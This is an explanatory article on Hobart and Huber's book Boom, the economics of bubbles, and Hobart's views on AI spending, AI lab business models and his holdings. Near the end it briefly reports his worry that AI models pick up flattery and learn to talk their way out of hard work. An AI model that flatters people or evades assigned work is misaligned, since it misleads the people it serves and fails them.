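Huber's test is whether believers expect the future to break with the present or continue it, but Theranos and the sellers of worthless tokens also promised a break. In a lecture excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Lunchtime Must-Read*, the economist José Scheinkman said that "we know next to nothing about false positives" when warning signs such as heavy trading are used to detect bubbles. He also doubted that governments should try to stop all bubbles, because technology bubbles may help growth.

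On waste, Hobart replies that a rich country can afford some expensive failures, even in AI. On fraud, he says he wants more founders like Elizabeth Holmes of Theranos and Adam Neumann of WeWork, whose projects take a lot of money and flop, though he hopes the next Holmes won't lie about life-saving treatments. He thinks exaggeration is fine as long as the claims are becoming true, but the founder is often the only person who knows whether they are. The New Atlantis warned that a reader of *Boom* could easily end up at the next Theranos, helping to maintain the pretense in the hope of a breakthrough.

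Huber concedes that bubbles can be very risky for individuals and industries, but says that over a long enough period the reward can be "civilizational". Ed Zitron (2026), in the newsletter essay *Premium*, objects that bubbles are always destructive and benefit only the wealthiest. The two could agree about who loses money and still disagree about whether later benefits make up for the losses.

Hobart and Huber both acknowledge the book's limits as a guide to policy. Hobart suggested special economic zones, where chip factories might be built first and face environmental review later. Huber said the only concrete recommendation that follows from *Boom* is "more collective illusion", and admitted that this was not an attractive political pitch. When Thompson asked Hobart whether the book was really an exhortation, he said yes, and that they wanted some readers to quit their jobs halfway through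 and start something crazy.

### What economists have found

Morck (2021) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. Innovation benefits many people besides the innovator, so society's return is several times that of the person who pays for it, and investors fund too little of it. Manias may compensate by drawing large sums into fashionable technologies, even though the last investors earn little.

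A project might cost 100 and return 90 to its investors and 200 to everyone else. Sensible investors would turn it down, but overexcited ones who expected 120 would fund it and lose 10, while society as a whole would gain 190. This gives Hobart and Huber a reason why a belief could be useful even when it turns out to be wrong, which their coordination argument does not provide.

But investors in a mania may also put money in the wrong places. In *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation* (2022), Haddad, Ho and Loualiche studied more than a million patents. During bubbles, an innovation raised its creator's share price by 40 percent more than later results justified. Competitors' profits suffered but their share prices barely moved, so investors seem not to have priced in the harm.

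Two bubbles built on the same vision could also end very differently depending on when prices fall. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) presents a model in which optimism has to last until companies have installed enough capital to reach a threshold. If share prices fall before then, the economy returns to where it started. If they fall afterwards, the capital stays and workers earn more.

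Bernstein, Kovvali and Zhang (2026), in *Economic Bubbles Can Be Constructive*, also separate constructive bubbles from destructive ones. Unlike Hobart and Huber, they suggest how governments and financial institutions can limit the damage from destructive bubbles. Jared Bernstein told the economist Paul Krugman in November 2026 that AI was "probably a bubble" but also likely to raise productivity significantly (Krugman, 2026, *bubbel trubbel*).

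### How the idea reached AI

*Boom* covers AI less than the book's later reputation might suggest. Hobart told City Journal that he and Huber tried not to spend much time on it because they saw many other potential bubbles, such as in healthcare and space. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen commented on AI risk in his endorsement of the book, but he was giving his own opinion rather than summarizing theirs.

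In one passage, Hobart and Huber describe people at OpenAI, Anthropic and similar companies who feel that they are among the few who understand AI, and so must build it first to get it right. Hobart and Huber think this mixture of fear and responsibility produces transformative technology. Their claim about researchers' motives can be true whether or not the fear is justified. Hobart said he was "not a huge believer" in existential risks from AI but tried to take them seriously.

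Thompson did most to apply the argument to AI. In November 2025, he called AI a bubble because OpenAI had made deals worth $1.4 trillion on reported revenue of $13 billion. He combined *Boom* with the work of Carlota Perez, who argued in 2002 that manias fund infrastructure that later generations use cheaply. In his account, Hobart and Huber added that bubbles create "cognitive capacity" because so many people work on related problems at once. For example, Microsoft, while competing with the browser company Netscape, developed a way to update part of a web page without reloading it, which later made office work in a browser possible.

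Thompson was less sure that AI would leave useful infrastructure behind. Fibre-optic cable lasts for decades, but most big cloud companies write off their AI chips over five years, and he thought even that might be too long. He was more hopeful about chip factories and power stations, which would still be useful after a crash.

By March 2026 he had changed his mind. In Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles* (2026), he argued that AI was not in a bubble, because AI agents could now work on tasks for hours and check their own results. Agents used far more computing power than chatbots, one person could direct several of them, and companies would pay for the extra productivity. Demand for computing already exceeded supply, so he thought the spending was justified. He added that such confidence might be a sign of a bubble.

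Thompson was using "bubble" in its ordinary sense, to mean spending that demand can't justify. Hobart and Huber would still call AI an inflection bubble if the spending paid off, because their definition includes bubbles whose believers turn out to be right.

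## What does Hobart do now, and what does he say about AI?

Hobart still writes The Diff, and he uses its readership to recruit for technology companies and to invest in startups. Mercury reported that in 2023 he had two contractors, one who helped with research and editing and answered recruiting enquiries, and a programmer who maintained the site. Nikhil Davar joined in August 2024 to work on research, operations and new ventures such as recruiting, according to The Diff.

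Hobart told Mercury that his long-term goal was something closer to a merchant bank. A merchant bank does some of the work of an investment bank, which earns fees by advising companies and helping them raise money, but it also invests its own money in deals. Hobart began with a syndicate on AngelList, a website where investors pool money to back startups. He found companies, wrote them up and raised money for them from the syndicate's members, nearly all of whom read The Diff.

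If 40 readers each put in $5,000, for example, a startup gets $200,000. The person who leads a syndicate usually takes a share of any profit. If that share were 20 percent and the stake tripled to $600,000, the leader would receive $80,000 and the readers $520,000. If the startup failed, the readers would lose their $200,000, while the leader would lose only any money of his own that he had invested. This gives a leader some reason to do too many deals.

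The recruiting service Diff Jobs advertises in The Diff. *Are the AI Labs Ready for the AI Backlash?*, an April 2026 issue, carried seven openings, five of which mentioned AI. One was for researchers at a new AI lab that trains models on video and was looking for people frustrated that the big labs weren't doing the same. None of the listings named the employer.

### Anomaly

Hobart is also a partner at Anomaly, a venture capital firm that backs very young companies in "frontier tech", such as weapons and robotics. Patrick Blumenthal started the firm in 2024. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Patrick Blumenthal*, he had worked at Village Global, a $500 million fund backed by Jeff Bezos and Bill Gates, and at On Deck while it grew from four people to over 250.

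Blumenthal announced his next fund on 9 April 2025, with Hobart and Huber joining him. Martin (2025) asked him about it the next day in *Interview with Patrick Blumenthal, Founder of Anomaly Fund*. Blumenthal said software startups became cheap to build once they could rent computing from Amazon and take payments through Stripe. He expects the same to happen in physical technology, because private companies now sell services that only government agencies used to have, like satellite launches and materials testing.

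Blumenthal has contacts in laboratories and among policymakers, and he helps his companies hire. He said Hobart knows how money and talent move between industries, and that The Diff's readership would act as a "bat signal" for unusual talent. He said less about Huber, but he did say that *Boom* supported his own view that small teams with a shared vision produce breakthroughs.

Blumenthal was promoting a new fund, and Martin had invested in the first one. Blumenthal also said that Hobart spots turning points months before markets do, and gave Silicon Valley Bank as an example. But Hobart wrote about the bank only two weeks before the run, and Martin had already written about it by then.

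Blumenthal named only one holding, Allen Control Systems, which designs gun turrets to shoot down drones and had just raised $30 million. He pointed out that armies now fire million-dollar missiles at $5,000 drones, so an attacker can send 200 drones for the price of one missile. Martin also mentioned a hypersonic weapons company and a design platform. Anomaly made these investments before Hobart arrived, so they don't reflect his own choices. In April 2026 Hobart told readers that Anomaly was actively investing, with a focus on defense, logistics, robotics and energy.

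### Why AI takes so much work to deploy

In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, Hobart argued that AI could increase the demand for workers. As Mercury summarised it, AI saves work once it is running, but companies need a lot of people to get it running, and that effort could bring back economic growth. For example, an insurer that wants software to read its claims has to gather old claims, mark the mistakes in them and rewrite its procedures. The insurer may need fewer people once the software is running, so the argument is strongest while companies are still installing the technology.

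Hobart still expects AI adoption to take a long time. In November 2025 he told TBPN, a daily technology show, that companies struggle with AI partly because they need someone to blame. If AI raises an employee's output from 10 reports a month to 1,000, and 5 percent contain an error, the company has 50 bad reports and it isn't clear whether the employee is at fault. He therefore expects large companies with reputations to protect to move slowly. He thinks new AI products will sell first to small companies that tolerate mistakes, and reach large companies as those customers grow, which is how Stripe spread.

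In The Diff's *What Would the Aftermath of the AI Bust Look Like?*, from around August 2025, Hobart compared language models to people, who also start out clever but unreliable and need years of training before they are useful. Rich countries spend about 5 percent of GDP on education, but he thinks the real figure is higher because office workers spend much of their time reading and working things out. By analogy, much of the work on AI remains to be done, in improving training and prompts and learning which model suits which task.

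Hobart wrote that if AI raises the normal rate of improvement in office work to 4 percent a year, people could lose their jobs for improving by only 3 percent. After five years, such a worker would produce about 5 percent less than the new standard. He thought the economy would be "more brutal" but also richer, with more tax revenue to soften the effects.

On TBPN he also predicted a "cognitive overclass" and a "cognitive underclass", and said people could choose between them. He expects that as thinking becomes optional in more work, some people will keep doing it because they enjoy it. He uses AI for research, such as finding examples of a phenomenon, but worries that it lets people write better than they can think. He compared these writers to people on steroids, whose muscles can lift weights that injure the rest of the body.

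### Overbuilding and what a bust would leave

Hobart's case for heavy spending on AI applies the argument of *Boom*. He told TBPN that if TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, doesn't believe in AI, it will build too few factories. Nvidia will then ship too few chips, and the labs will have to choose between training new models and running existing ones. If everyone is wildly optimistic, each supplier builds enough for the others. Even a company that builds more than current demand requires will end up with too little capacity, provided demand keeps growing until the factories open, as Hobart assumed.

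The hosts asked Hobart about Ben Thompson's worry that AI chips lose their value within a few years. He replied that old chips become worthless mainly because newer ones do more work with the same electricity, so if companies stop buying new chips, the old ones stay useful for longer. Power stations take years to build, and gas turbine manufacturers can make customers pay even if they regret the order. A crash could therefore leave plenty of cheap electricity.

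Suppose an old chip uses 30 cents of electricity to produce a million tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. If new chips push the price of a million tokens down to 25 cents, the old chip is worthless even though it still works. If the new chips never arrive and the price stays at 50 cents, the old chip earns 20 cents per million tokens. If the price of electricity then halves, it earns 35 cents.

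But the price may not stay at 50 cents. In his August essay, Hobart described a "Great Token Glut", in which labs stop training bigger models and use the spare chips to run existing ones, so those models become much cheaper to use. This would help companies that build products on other firms' models, because their main cost would fall and no better general model would arrive to replace their products. It could hurt chip owners. Hobart said that CoreWeave, which rents out chips, does best if AI is useful but doesn't improve so fast that its chips become obsolete. Models have improved a great deal since the essay, so the slowdown he imagined hasn't happened.

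He also thought it would be historically normal to conclude in a few years that the last $200 billion of AI spending had been unnecessary for the time being. Britain spent 15 to 20 percent of a year's GDP on railways over a few years in the 1840s, and after the panic of 1893 bankrupt companies owned a quarter of American railway miles. But demand usually survived. For example, Americans used as much electricity in 1935 as at the 1929 peak.

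Hobart seemed most worried that a crash would make investors refuse to invest in AI at all. Mark Zuckerberg could start Facebook when investors were still cautious after the dot-com crash because he needed little more than a laptop. But an AI lab needs so much money that if investors leave, Hobart said, "progress actually stops". He worried less about debt, because he thinks today's technology executives know their history.

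### How AI labs might make money

Ordinary software costs very little to supply to one more user, but an AI company pays for computing every time someone uses its model. The Diff noted in April 2026 that the heaviest users also seem to increase their use fastest, though Hobart called the evidence anecdotal. A customer might pay $100 a month and use $40 of computing. If the customer's token use triples each year while the cost per token halves, the monthly computing will cost $60 after one year, $90 after two and $135 after three, which is more than the customer pays. This is why software companies are adding usage charges.

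Training the best models also costs so much that only a few companies can do it. In The Diff's *Longreads Open Thread 181* (2026), Hobart grouped frontier labs with makers of commercial jets. Such companies may quietly avoid taking each other's customers, or their plans may add up to more than the whole market. If four labs each build enough capacity to serve 30 percent of the market, a sixth of their total capacity will have no customers. Hobart found it hard to predict which outcome such an industry will reach, but thought slightly high profits were more stable.

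The Diff's most ambitious forecast for a single lab came in *Routers, Apps, AGI*, around October 2025. The essay is written as "we", so it may not be Hobart's work alone. OpenAI had just let other companies run their apps inside ChatGPT. A business that was paying more and more to win each customer could describe the problem to ChatGPT, which might recommend a software product, a consultant or a new head of marketing. OpenAI could then learn whether the recommendation had worked. Meta, by contrast, can see that someone bought a T-shirt from an advertisement, but not whether they ever wore it. Better information would improve the recommendations, which would attract more companies and produce more information.

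According to the essay, this could make OpenAI one of the most valuable companies in history. But a system that knows which product works best could still earn more by recommending whichever seller pays the most, as in the ad bidding Hobart discussed in his 2020 essay on big technology companies.

The essay also suggests that people should stop thinking of artificial general intelligence as something that takes everyone's job, and ask whether it could direct people and money to where they are most productive. This is good for workers only if humans are still the best choice for solving enough problems.

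### The backlash essay

In April 2026 Hobart asked whether the AI labs were ready for the public to turn against them. He began with a motive that also appears in *Boom*, that the labs' founders feared AI could end the world but felt they had to build it first because someone else would build it anyway. He compared them to an imaginary John D. Rockefeller who discovers the greenhouse effect and founds Standard Oil so that monopoly prices will make people burn less oil.

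Hobart thinks the AI labs' founders were probably sincere about the danger, although they also had the usual interest in power and money. The labs were making apocalyptic claims long before journalists or politicians paid attention. This is better evidence of sincerity for the first lab than for later ones, since Hobart also pointed out that once one lab warns of danger, a rival that plays it down sounds less serious.

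The warnings now help the labs' opponents. The best-informed people predicting that AI will help hackers, let amateurs make bioweapons or wipe out office jobs often work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A hostile politician can easily get these predictions from their latest podcast. Hobart was reporting other people's predictions. He himself thinks AI will eliminate some jobs, create others and move a lot of wealth around, as other general-purpose technologies have.

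He thought the labs had wanted governments to prepare for those losses. If output rises from 100 to 110 while wages fall from 60 to 50, profits rise from 40 to 60. If companies put the extra profit into safe assets, somebody else has to buy what workers no longer can. The government can borrow or tax that money and then spend it. Hobart considers borrowing and taxing much the same, except that lending is voluntary.

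Politicians did little until voters got worried. By contrast, Congress passed laws on electronic privacy and computer hacking in the mid-1980s, and on online piracy in the late 1990s, about a decade before broadband was common. Travel agents and video shop clerks were not yet losing their jobs to the internet during these debates.

It is also hard to win an election by promising growth, because nearly everyone wants it. Opposing AI can set a politician apart, since the left can attack big companies and the right can attack what Hobart calls "polyamorous vegan nerds". He concluded that if a lab will pay someone $5 million a year to automate jobs, there must be "more votes in appealing to the soon-to-be-automated than the automators".

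This last step doesn't fully follow. A $5 million salary shows that a lab expects a lot of revenue, but some of that could come from new uses of AI rather than from replacing workers. Many voters also belong to neither group and might welcome cheaper legal advice. Hobart himself said that polls showed AI was slightly popular, and that people over 65, who tell pollsters they dislike it, love AI-generated pictures on Facebook.

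Hobart, who had already expressed doubts about existential risk to City Journal, didn't say how likely he thought a catastrophe was or propose any law. In The Diff's *Uncanny AI*, also from about April 2026, he joked that OpenAI's prospectus would have to mention that its products might turn the universe into paperclips, a standard example of an AI pursuing a trivial goal. His serious but milder worry was that models pick up human habits such as flattery because people prefer models they like. He expects models to get better at talking their way out of hard work.

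He has been more specific about payments between AI agents. In The Diff's *Longreads Open Thread 178* (2026), he thought it was probably fine to have different rules for payments in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a fixed value, if there is a human at either end. He wrote that mild harm is acceptable "as long as you have someone to sue". Being able to sue may work for a lost payment, but not for damage too large for any company to pay for.

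### What he discloses

Under the backlash essay, Hobart disclosed that he owned shares in Meta and Alphabet, which both train AI models. He disclosed a holding in Nvidia elsewhere in the same issue. In October, The Diff had listed Amazon among his holdings, along with Meta and Alphabet. The April issue discussed Meta's deal to use Amazon's chips without mentioning Amazon shares, so he may have sold them.

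These notes show which way he has bet but not how much. In the backlash essay, he warned of something that could hurt Meta and Alphabet, so it is not an obvious attempt to help his investments. His case for overbuilding deserves more caution, because Nvidia sells the chips and Anomaly invests in energy, which AI companies need in large amounts. Hobart admitted on TBPN that he would be among those who looked stupid if the market fell.

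OpenAI bought TBPN a few months after that interview. Hobart compared the deal to artistic patronage, in which patrons can't tell artists what to make but can pay those who already make what the patrons like. Employers who hire through Diff Jobs could have a similar influence on him. Because the listings don't name the employers, readers can't tell when he is writing about a client or one of its competitors.
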